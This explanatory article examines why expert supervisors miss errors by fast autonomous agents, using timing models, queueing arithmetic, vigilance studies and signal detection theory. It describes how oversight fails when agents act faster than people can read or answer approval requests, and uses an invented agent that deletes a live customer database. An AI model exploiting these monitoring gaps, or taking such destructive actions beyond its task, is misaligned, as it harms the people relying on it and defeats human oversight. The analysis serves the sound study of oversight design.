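# Why expert supervisors still fail to catch fast-acting autonomous agents

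## The supervisor's job and why expertise was expected to be enough

An autonomous agent is software that takes a series of actions toward a goal a person has set, with some freedom in choosing them. Current agents write and run code, edit files, query databases, send email and buy things. They make mistakes, so the organisations that use them usually appoint a supervisor, who is responsible for noticing the agent's errors and stopping them. The natural candidate is someone who knows the work, such as a programmer for a coding agent or a pilot for an autopilot. These experts often catch errors that others would miss, but they also let serious ones through, especially when the machine acts faster than they can check.

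Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A machine does the work, and a person sets goals, watches and steps in. Long before today's agents, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied it for undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and an operator on the surface had to cope with murky pictures and delayed signals. A computer could run the arm by itself for short periods, under restricted conditions, while the operator planned the task, gave the orders, monitored the work and intervened when it went wrong. In one laboratory system of the period, an operator could store a list of commands for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, run the list with one button, and halt the arm with another.

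### Three ways to supervise an agent

A supervisor can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent run with the power to interrupt it, or review the results afterwards. When approval is required, the software holds each action until the supervisor answers an approval request, which is a prompt to allow or refuse it. When the supervisor is monitoring, the agent acts without waiting for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists all three as forms of human oversight, but notes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them.

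Developers therefore mix the methods. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes a common compromise in which the agent runs alone until the software detects a risk, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and only then prompts a person. The supervisor has far fewer questions to answer but depends on the software to detect risks first, so an action it wrongly classes as routine goes through without a question.

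The method of supervision determines what the supervisor sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent systems, points out that a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command. The command may name the wrong file even if the plan is sound.

### The steps of a catch

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy a test database, which is only a practice copy. The live database, which holds customers' orders, has a similar name. The agent connects to the live one and starts deleting old records while a database administrator monitors its work. This case is invented, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the silent deletion of files among the real hazards of agents. For the administrator to save the orders, six things have to happen in sequence.

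1. A sign appears. The agent's log shows the address of the live database. If the screen shows only a summary such as "removing old records", there is no sign yet, and no amount of knowledge will reveal one.
2. The administrator notices it. She knows that the address is the line worth reading and can pick it out of a full screen, where a newcomer would start at the top. She does have to be looking at that screen.
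3. She understands it. Knowledge probably saves the most time here. She recognises the live address at sight; a newcomer would have to look it up or ask a colleague.
4. She decides what to do. A colleague may have authorised the change, and halting a half-finished deletion could leave the records inconsistent. Knowing the consequences helps her choose quickly, although an expert can also think of more innocent explanations than a beginner can.
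5. She issues a stop. She needs to know which control halts the agent and which merely closes its window. Twenty years of database work do not help with that, but a month with this particular agent does.
6. The stop takes effect. The agent halts, yet the database may go on executing a command it has already received. Only the engineering of the system can shorten this step.

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign and the moment the harm takes effect. The administrator's knowledge can shorten the steps between seeing the sign and issuing the stop, but it cannot make the sign appear earlier or the stop work faster. If the database finishes the deletion before even an instant reaction could halt it, the orders are lost however skilled the administrator is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that a person in the loop is no real control if they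 receive the wrong evidence or step in after the change has happened.

If the agent has to request approval, the deletion waits for the supervisor's answer, so she has as long as she likes to apply what she knows. But the request still has to include the sign that something is wrong. "Delete 40,000 old records?" looks fine if the address is missing, and a supervisor who answers such prompts all day may stop reading them closely. Reviewing the deletion afterwards also gives her time, and perhaps a fuller record, but by then she can only repair the damage. That may be enough if there is a good backup, but it would not be if the agent had sent 40,000 emails instead.

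### Hits, misses and false alarms

A supervisor who flags a harmful action scores a hit, and one who lets it through has a miss. Flagging a sound action is a false alarm. Hits alone are a poor measure of skill, since anyone can catch every error by stopping everything. In live operation, a supervisor must also catch the error in time. If an administrator spots the wrong address a minute after the orders have gone, the result for the company is still a miss.

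When a supervisor's hits fall, there are two quite different possibilities. She may have become worse at telling harmful actions from sound ones, or she may see them as well as before and want stronger evidence before she flags anything. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of harmful actions she flags and *F* the share of sound actions she flags. Then

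*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The first quantity, *d′*, measures sensitivity, or how well she tells the two kinds of action apart. The second, *c*, measures her reluctance to flag. The invented figures below are for a supervisor who judges 100 harmful and 1,000 sound actions.

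| | Harmful actions flagged | Sound actions flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 100 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Later, if she is less willing to flag | 70 | 20 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Later, if she sees errors less well | 70 | 300 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both changes cost her the same 20 hits. Only the false alarms reveal which one has happened, so a study that reports nothing but caught errors cannot tell them apart. (The formulas also assume that the evidence for sound and for harmful actions follows two normal curves of equal width, which real tasks match only roughly.)

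The remedy depends on why the supervisor fails to act. A supervisor who no longer sees the errors may need a clearer display, a rest or more knowledge. One who has become reluctant to intervene may need a less disruptive way to pause the agent, or a manager who does not complain about pauses. Some reluctance is reasonable. If an agent errs once in ten thousand actions and every halt loses an hour of work, a supervisor who flags each faint doubt will do more harm than good, and an experienced supervisor will have learned that.

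### Three kinds of expertise

Calling a supervisor an expert can refer to three things. Subject expertise is knowledge of the work itself, such as databases, flying or radiology. Tool experience is time spent using a particular automated system. Failure practice is direct experience of seeing and catching that system's errors. In the example, the administrator's subject expertise lets her recognise the live address, and she knows from tool experience where the log shows it and which button works. If she also has failure practice, having already seen this agent confuse two similar names, she will check the address first.

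A supervisor can easily have expertise in the work and experience with the agent but no practice with its failures. A senior administrator may be using the agent for the first time today. A colleague may have used it every day for a year without seeing it do serious damage, and so have learned its display, how it tends to behave, and that it is usually right. Practice with failures is the hardest of the three to get because a reliable system rarely fails.

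Subject expertise also covers less than a job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field. Their example is an experienced software developer who has an agent write code in a programming language new to the developer. The developer looks like the right supervisor but lacks much of the knowledge that would make an error look odd.

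### The case for experts

There are still good reasons to put experts in charge. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), cites studies of workers moving an industrial process to a new setting. Experienced operators used the fewest possible actions and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge adds that written procedures cannot cover every event, so somebody has to understand the process well enough to handle the events they leave out.

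The gaps are wider with agents. Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so tests before release cannot cover every failure and somebody has to judge the actions as they happen. They think each of those judgements requires an expert in the task. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a broader case for skilled people. It argues that safety specialists tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though few of their own remedies, including training and procedures, would work without people who adapt.

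The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the expectation a legal duty for high-risk systems. Its *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". *Article 14* requires the system to let those people detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (following a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence) and stop the system safely. Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law.

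### Bainbridge's objection

The classic argument against relying on expert supervisors comes from the same paper by Bainbridge, which deals mainly with industrial plants and takes some examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to a person, who in practice watches the machine and takes over when something abnormal happens. Taking over is the hardest part of the job and requires above-average skill, but operators no longer do the routine work that used to maintain their skill.

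Physical skills lose their fine timing without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge becomes harder to recall when it isn't used, and it develops properly only through use and feedback, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also lose their sense of what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas a person who must take over suddenly has almost no sense of its state. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. At one plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process back to manual.

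She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training, because the work itself no longer provides any practice.

Bainbridge's second argument applies even if the operator's skills have not faded. A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should be relied on to assess the results, and Bainbridge calls the operator's job "an impossible task".

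The two arguments have different limits. Skills take time to fade, and a developer who supervises an agent in the morning and writes code in the afternoon is still practising. The second argument applies from the first day, but only to errors that a supervisor cannot recognise without redoing the machine's reasoning. Mistakes about which of 40,000 records are obsolete may be of that kind. But anyone who knows the live database's address can see that deleting from it is wrong, whatever the agent's reasoning. The paper relies on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, so it is a better guide to where to look for failures than to how often they occur.

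Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. They go further than Bainbridge and argue that supervising erodes the abilities it requires. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they correctly respond that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that is already running. Their evidence that agents erode skill is weaker, because some of it is self-reported and some comes from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing.

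How much a skilled operator can do also depends on how quickly things go wrong. Bainbridge wrote that manual shutdown is acceptable when a process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators need to practise their responses often on a realistic simulator until they become reflexes. For failures that take a few seconds and give no warning, as in some nuclear reactors, she held that the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

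## Time models: when an agent's actions outrun human review

Some arithmetic makes Bainbridge's distinction between failures that take minutes and failures that take seconds more exact. A supervisor who is monitoring an agent catches an error only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(issue the stop) + *t*(stop takes effect) < *W*

where *W* is the intervention window. Nuclear safety analysts make much the same comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, has funded work on estimating the probability that an operator's task takes longer than the time available before harm occurs. The NRC method behind those estimates divides an operator's action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The last of these can be slow, as anyone who has tried to reach a colleague by phone in an emergency will know.

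### Fitting a catch into the window

The times below are plausible but made up. They are for the database administrator whose agent has started deleting customers' orders, and for a newcomer who knows neither databases nor this agent.

| Step | Administrator | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the address in the log | 4 s | 15 s |
| Understand that it is the live database | 2 s | 60 s |
| Decide to stop the agent | 8 s | 30 s |
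| Find and press the right control | 3 s | 12 s |
| Stop takes effect | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 20 s | 120 s |

People's times vary from one attempt to the next. If these totals are medians, and about two-thirds of attempts take between half and twice the median (a lognormal distribution), the chance of being too late depends on the window as follows.

| Intervention window | Administrator too late | Newcomer too late |
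|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 87% | over 99% |
| 1 minute | 6% | 84% |
| 10 minutes | under 1% | 1% |

In one real incident, an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. In a window that short, the administrator and the newcomer both usually fail. The administrator's knowledge helps most when they have one minute, because she is usually in time and the newcomer usually isn't. With ten minutes, both nearly always succeed.

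If the agent does the same damage ten times faster, the one-minute window shrinks to six seconds. The administrator's chance of being too late rises from 6% to 96%, although she knows as much as before. More knowledge would not help much. Even if it halved the time she takes to notice, understand and decide, she would still need 13 seconds.

People also need a minimum amount of time to react. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,466 adults to press one mouse button when they saw a blue letter P and the other button for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average, even though they had practised, knew which letters to expect, and did not have to work out what a blue P implied. A supervisor reading a log has to do much more. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that elite experts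 still deliberate when they have less than a minute, but that some events leave no time even for intuition, only for a reflex such as swerving to avoid a deer.

Stock markets regularly produce events close to that floor. In an ultrafast extreme event, or mini flash crash, a share price moves at least 0.8% in one direction over about ten trades within a second and a half. Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 of them and attributed them to an "all-machine phase" of trading too fast for people to intervene in. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, dispute that explanation. They found 5,529 events in data from 2007 and 2008, and in about 60% of them a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed such an order, so the events need not come from algorithms reacting to one another.

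Their timestamps were accurate only to the second, which is coarse for this purpose. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much finer data on 100 heavily traded stocks a year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. These counts are weak evidence of a trend, because 492 of the 2021 events fell on one day, during a short squeeze. They think the main cause is a momentary shortage of buy or sell orders, which lets a modest trade move the price a long way.

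This dispute is about what starts the events, but a supervisor would be too late either way. Even if a person places the first order, the price looks ordinary until the jump begins, and the jump is over within a second and a half. The much larger flash crash of 6 May 2010 was also too fast for people to stop. Braun and colleagues recount that exchanges cancelled some of the trades later that day and regulators later limited how far prices may move in a short period, remedies that don't depend on anyone reacting in time.

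### How much there is to read

The four-second estimate for noticing the address assumed that the administrator was looking at the right part of the screen. Agents write a lot, and they write more for experts. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so the novice would need two and a half minutes to read the output from one prompt, and the expert more than 13.

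Part of this gap arises because experts bring different work. When the researchers compared sessions with the same kind of task, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up their five-point expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. From novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more words. On comparable work, then, the expert would have roughly four minutes of reading and the novice two and a half, which is a much smaller difference. But an expert who is shown 3,200 words still has to check all of them.

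The study measured expertise by having Claude read each transcript and rate the user on three signals: how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating applies to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. This is close to subject expertise, but using it to test whether experts catch more errors is a problem, because correcting Claude made a high rating more likely.

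The longer output was not associated with worse results. After adjusting for differences in the work, 15% of novice sessions ended in "verified success", meaning the user achieved the goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. For intermediate users and above, the figure was 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Expertise helps people get what they want from an agent, but a session can pass its tests and still contain a harmful change that nobody noticed, and the study would count it as a success.

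Much of an agent's output is routine, and an expert knows which parts she can skip. She has to skip some of it anyway to keep up with a running agent. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), while an adult reads non-fiction at about 5.3. At those rates, a supervisor can read 11 to 16% of the text as it appears. Agents pause to run tests and wait for other programs, which gives her some time to catch up, but code is probably slower to read than non-fiction.

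If the expert spends the same two and a half minutes that the novice needs, she reads 600 of her 3,200 words, or 19%. If a single line reveals the error and she picks what to read at random, she has a 19% chance of seeing it. She will do far better if she knows where such errors tend to appear. She may do worse than chance if the error is somewhere she has learned to regard as routine.

### When the agent has to wait

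An agent that must wait for approval cannot outrun its supervisor on any single action, which is a good reason to require approval for the most dangerous ones. But companies use agents to get work done, and that work waits until the supervisor answers. Instead of having to react quickly, the supervisor is under pressure to answer more requests an hour, with less attention for each.

Say that agents send her 100 approval requests an hour and she spends 30 seconds on each. That fills 50 minutes of every hour, or 83% of her time. If the requests came at regular intervals and each took exactly 30 seconds, none would have to wait. Real requests come in bunches. The simplest queueing model assumes that they arrive at random, that the time each one needs varies randomly around the average (with an exponential distribution), and that one person answers them in order. The average time from request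 to answer is then

*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of requests that arrive in an hour and *μ* is the number she could answer in an hour of continuous work. With *λ* = 100 and *μ* = 120, *T* is a twentieth of an hour, or three minutes.

| Average time spent on each request | Share of her time filled | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 56% | 45 s |
| 30 s | 83% | 3 min |
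| 35 s | 97% | 21 min |
| 45 s | 125% | grows without limit |

Spending five more seconds thinking about each request makes the delay seven times as long. At 45 seconds per request, she can answer only 80 of the 100 that arrive each hour, so after eight hours she has a backlog of 160. She would probably struggle well before she reached full capacity. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 30 seconds per request, she would be busy 70% of the time with 84 requests an hour.

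Expertise can let a reviewer keep up with an agent's requests when a slower colleague could not. For example, a specialist may need 30 seconds per request where the colleague needs 45. But if she becomes suspicious and reads each request more carefully, she may need 45 seconds too. A backlog then grows, and the easiest way to clear it is to read less.

The backlog grows without limit only if new requests keep arriving while earlier ones wait. If ten agents each stop until they get an answer, at most ten requests can be outstanding, and the agents slow down to the supervisor's pace. There are good safety reasons for making agents wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, above which the system must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that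 review AI output, would cap reviewers' total time, for instance at 100 hours a week, so that the review stays substantive.

These rules work if the organisation is willing to leave agents idle or pay for more reviewers. Adding a second reviewer is surprisingly effective. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, gives the queueing formula for several reviewers. With two reviewers at 45 seconds per request, the formula implies an average wait of about 29 seconds before review starts. The framework also bases what to escalate on how many reviewers are available, and one of its options for an overloaded queue is to refuse actions by default.

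The agents could also ask less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents competing for one person's attention, each able to look for missing information itself, even after it has asked. This would reduce the number of questions about facts, but it would not help with a request for permission to delete 40,000 records, which needs a second opinion.

### How many agents one person can run

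Robotics researchers approached the same limit by counting machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time (NT) as how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time (IT) is, roughly, how long the user then needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots that one person can run is the fan-out:

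FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a coding agent can work for 12 minutes before it needs checking, and each check takes 3 minutes, the fan-out, or number of agents one supervisor can run, is 12/3 + 1 = 5. After she checks the first agent, checking the other four takes 12 minutes, and then the first is due for another check. An expert who can check an agent in 2 minutes could run seven.

The schedule has no slack in it. Cummings and Mitchell point out that two machines may need attention at once, so that one has to wait, and that the operator may not realise that a machine needs attention at all. They add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

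FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits an average of 3 minutes before the supervisor gets to it, the fan-out drops from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3.

In a simulation used to measure the waits, each participant supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve an aircraft's problem once they turned to it. Aircraft that queued behind another problem waited 35 seconds. When the operator hadn't noticed a problem, the average wait was 264 seconds. Adding the waits to the formula for how many aircraft one person could manage cut the estimate by between 36 and 67%, depending on the computer support.

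In one version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This was supposed to remove most of the operator's work, but the estimate still fell by 36% because people failed to notice other problems. In another version, the computer pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. The differences between versions are uncertain because there were only 12 participants, three for each version. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated unmanned ones in service, so the experiment does not show how much an experienced operator would have reduced the waits.

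Subject expertise probably shortens only part of the interaction time. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides that time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving it the command. Expertise should help most with solving the problem. Choosing and recalling take longer as the number of robots grows, even for an expert.

An expert may even run fewer machines because she spots problems earlier. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. The results were too high because real users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter tasks when they did not trust it. Both habits lower the fan-out, but companies want supervisors to redirect early. Neglect time is also hard to define for an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing.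 Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can approach its target quickly while entering a cul-de-sac. Similarly, an agent that is rapidly deleting the wrong records is making good progress by its own measure.

In practice, developers choose to run only a few agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced programmers who regularly run coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and the most anyone had supervised directly was eight, though one had also handed small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers then gave 16 developers a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. With it, they supervised about one more agent at peak and finished more work, but they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents.

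### Choosing what to skip

All these models treat the time spent on an item as given. In practice, supervisors decide how long to spend, and experts decide differently from beginners. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* cites chess studies in which players made familiar opening moves quickly and spent longer in the middle of the game, and the time per move varied more among stronger players. A good reviewer of approval requests would presumably approve most of them quickly to leave time to study a few.

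This makes requests wait longer, even if the average review time stays the same. Suppose she spends 10 seconds on each of 90 requests and three and a half minutes on each of the other 10. The average is still 30 seconds and she is still busy 83% of the time, but requests pile up behind each long one, and the average wait before she starts on a request rises from two and a half minutes to more than six. She can avoid some of this delay by setting the difficult requests aside, if the software lets her.

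Whether this is worthwhile depends on which ten requests she picks, and queueing theory does not cover that choice. She has three and a half minutes to apply her expertise to the harmful request if it is among the ten, but only ten seconds if it looks like the other ninety. Timing models also cannot predict whether she will keep looking for unusual requests after several hours in which every request has been fine.

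## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

Psychologists have studied long, uneventful watches since the Second World War, when British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay and searched radar screens for the "blips" that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, recounts that the observers were extensively trained and obviously motivated, yet missed more and more submarines as a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

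### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a plain dial with a single pointer that jumped forward about once a second. About 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice as far. Participants from the British armed forces watched for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

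Later experiments found this decline in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023) notes that the decline can appear within five minutes if the task is demanding.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a half-hour break or even a telephone call reduced or removed it, as did telling people how well they were doing, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

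The clock test does not test subject expertise, because anyone can see a pointer jump. The radar crews are better evidence that training does not prevent the decline. But an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981) suggests that some kinds of skill are less prone to it. They gave people several hundred practice trials, until recognising the signal had become automatic. Detection then held steady for the whole session, and declined only in tasks that still took deliberate effort. If the same is true of the database administrator, she will still recognise the live address late in her shift, but her judgement of which records are obsolete will get worse.

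### What makes the decline steeper

Most of what a watcher sees is background, such as the pointer's ordinary jumps. When background events come faster, people miss more signals and detection usually falls more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. People also do worse when signals are rare or appear at unpredictable times or places.

Parasuraman (1979) tested how speed combines with memory. Participants heard either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a faint tone inside a burst of noise, so they could judge each sound on its own. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than they remembered the usual tone being. Sensitivity (*d′*) fell only when people had to compare from memory at the fast rate. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which indicates that participants became more reluctant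 to respond.

A supervisor reading an agent's log often has to compare from memory too, because whether a deletion is correct depends on what somebody asked for an hour ago. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in a much wider range of tasks than Parasuraman's work implied, with an average effect size of 0.71. Only five conditions combined a fast event rate, comparison from memory and symbolic material such as digits, the combination closest to reading a log. Their average effect size was 0.76, but five conditions are too few to rely on.

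### Why detection falls

The most popular explanation is that continuous watching uses up a limited supply of attention. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended it in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), and *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) still calls it the predominant account. The explanation fits the finding that fast events and memory demands make performance worse. It fits Mackworth's telephone call less well, because taking a call gives little rest.

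Other researchers think that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. Experiments by Adams and colleagues in the 1960s support this view. People watched complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal might appear, and over several hours their detection declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. If overload alone caused the decline, these displays should have produced the worst declines. But more demand seems to help only up to a point, because Jerison (1963) found that when people watched three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal onward.

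A third possibility is that people learn during a session that signals are rarer than they expected, and sensibly demand stronger evidence before they report one. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this. Participants reported too many signals at first, and the number of reports then dropped towards the true number.

In principle, *d′* and *c* should show which explanation is right, since learning of this kind should change only *c*. But people in these experiments make very few false alarms. Once false alarms reach zero they cannot fall further, so a watcher who is only growing more reluctant to respond appears to be losing sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they included the names of other creatures as tempting wrong answers. The usual calculation showed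 a loss of sensitivity, but the loss disappeared when they compared responses to the real targets with responses to the tempting wrong answers.

Mind-wandering can also look like a combination of reluctance to report signals and lost sensitivity, because a watcher whose mind has wandered produces neither hits nor false alarms. Researchers can separate these by varying how obvious the signal is, since an inattentive watcher misses even obvious signals that one with reduced sensitivity would still catch. One study that used this method found all three. When other researchers applied it to a larger dataset, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses of attention.

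Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to prevail, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open question after more than 75 years. The cause matters for experts because their knowledge helps more against some causes than others. Someone who knows the live database's address has more than enough sensitivity to recognize it, but that does not help her when her mind wanders.

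### Rare targets in plain view

Unlike Mackworth's double jump, which was over in a moment, an airport X-ray stays on the screen until the screener decides about it. Even so, people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). In many tasks since then, making targets rarer has raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30 or 40%.

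*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were about 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

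Haste alone doesn't explain why people miss rare targets. If they missed them only because they had got used to quickly answering "no", they should rush to answer "yes" when nearly every bag contains a weapon. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment that tested this with simulated baggage, 98% of which contained a target. People raised more false alarms but did not answer "yes" any faster. However, searchers do look at fewer objects in each bag when targets are rare, according to eye-tracking studies cited in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019).

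Telling people after every decision whether they were right makes the effect larger. In a search for rare targets, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may explain why Mackworth's participants, by contrast, did better with feedback. A supervisor whose agent keeps completing its work without trouble gets similar feedback.

People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes research by Mitroff and Biggs (2013) on about 200 million trials of a phone game in which players search luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The players were not professionals, but the gap suggests that most laboratory studies, which use targets that appear 2 to 5% of the time, may understate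 the problem for a supervisor whose agent goes badly wrong once in a thousand actions.

### Whether professionals do better

Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners as part of their final evaluation. The screeners, too, caught more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. They had training but little time on the job, so the result does not rule out a benefit from years of practice.

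Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 breast-imaging specialists with 5 to 30 years of experience. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but they were spread over nine months, so only about 1% of all the mammograms the specialists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the specialists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

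| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the specialists had missed at work. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to reluctance to flag cases, as in other prevalence studies. Calculating *d′* and *c* from their percentages suggests that reluctance explains only part of the difference. Reluctance was higher at work (*c* of 0.2 against −0.3), but sensitivity was also lower (*d′* of 1.4 against 1.8). These figures are rough because there were 50 cases of each kind, and the difference in healthy cases flagged could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues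 reply, reasonably, that people would be expected to try harder for real patients than for an experiment.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, compared 24 people who had checked identity cards for a living with 54 who had not. Each judged whether 100 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Both groups accepted more fakes when one card in ten was fake than when half were. However, each professional saw only one of three proportions of fakes, so there were only about eight professionals per proportion, too few to detect a moderate advantage over the other group.

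Professionals can be better at the task itself. Weatherford and colleagues cite a study in which passport officers beat novices at matching photographs of strangers. But rarity appears to reduce experts' performance about as much as everyone else's, so they start from a higher level and still decline. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how far their willingness to flag shifts when targets are rare.

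Remedies have been hard to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, among them forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only one worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. (Planted test cases in real work rest on the same idea.)

### Why a sensible supervisor flags less

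Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that the supervisor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and she flags 90 of them. She also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of her flags that are right is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

The supervisor's flags are still informative, since an action she flags is 18 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But she halts the agent unnecessarily 55 times for every correct halt, and her colleagues will notice the false alarms.

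Signal detection theory gives the best policy for someone in her position. She should flag an action only if

*L* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*C*(false alarm) / *C*(miss))

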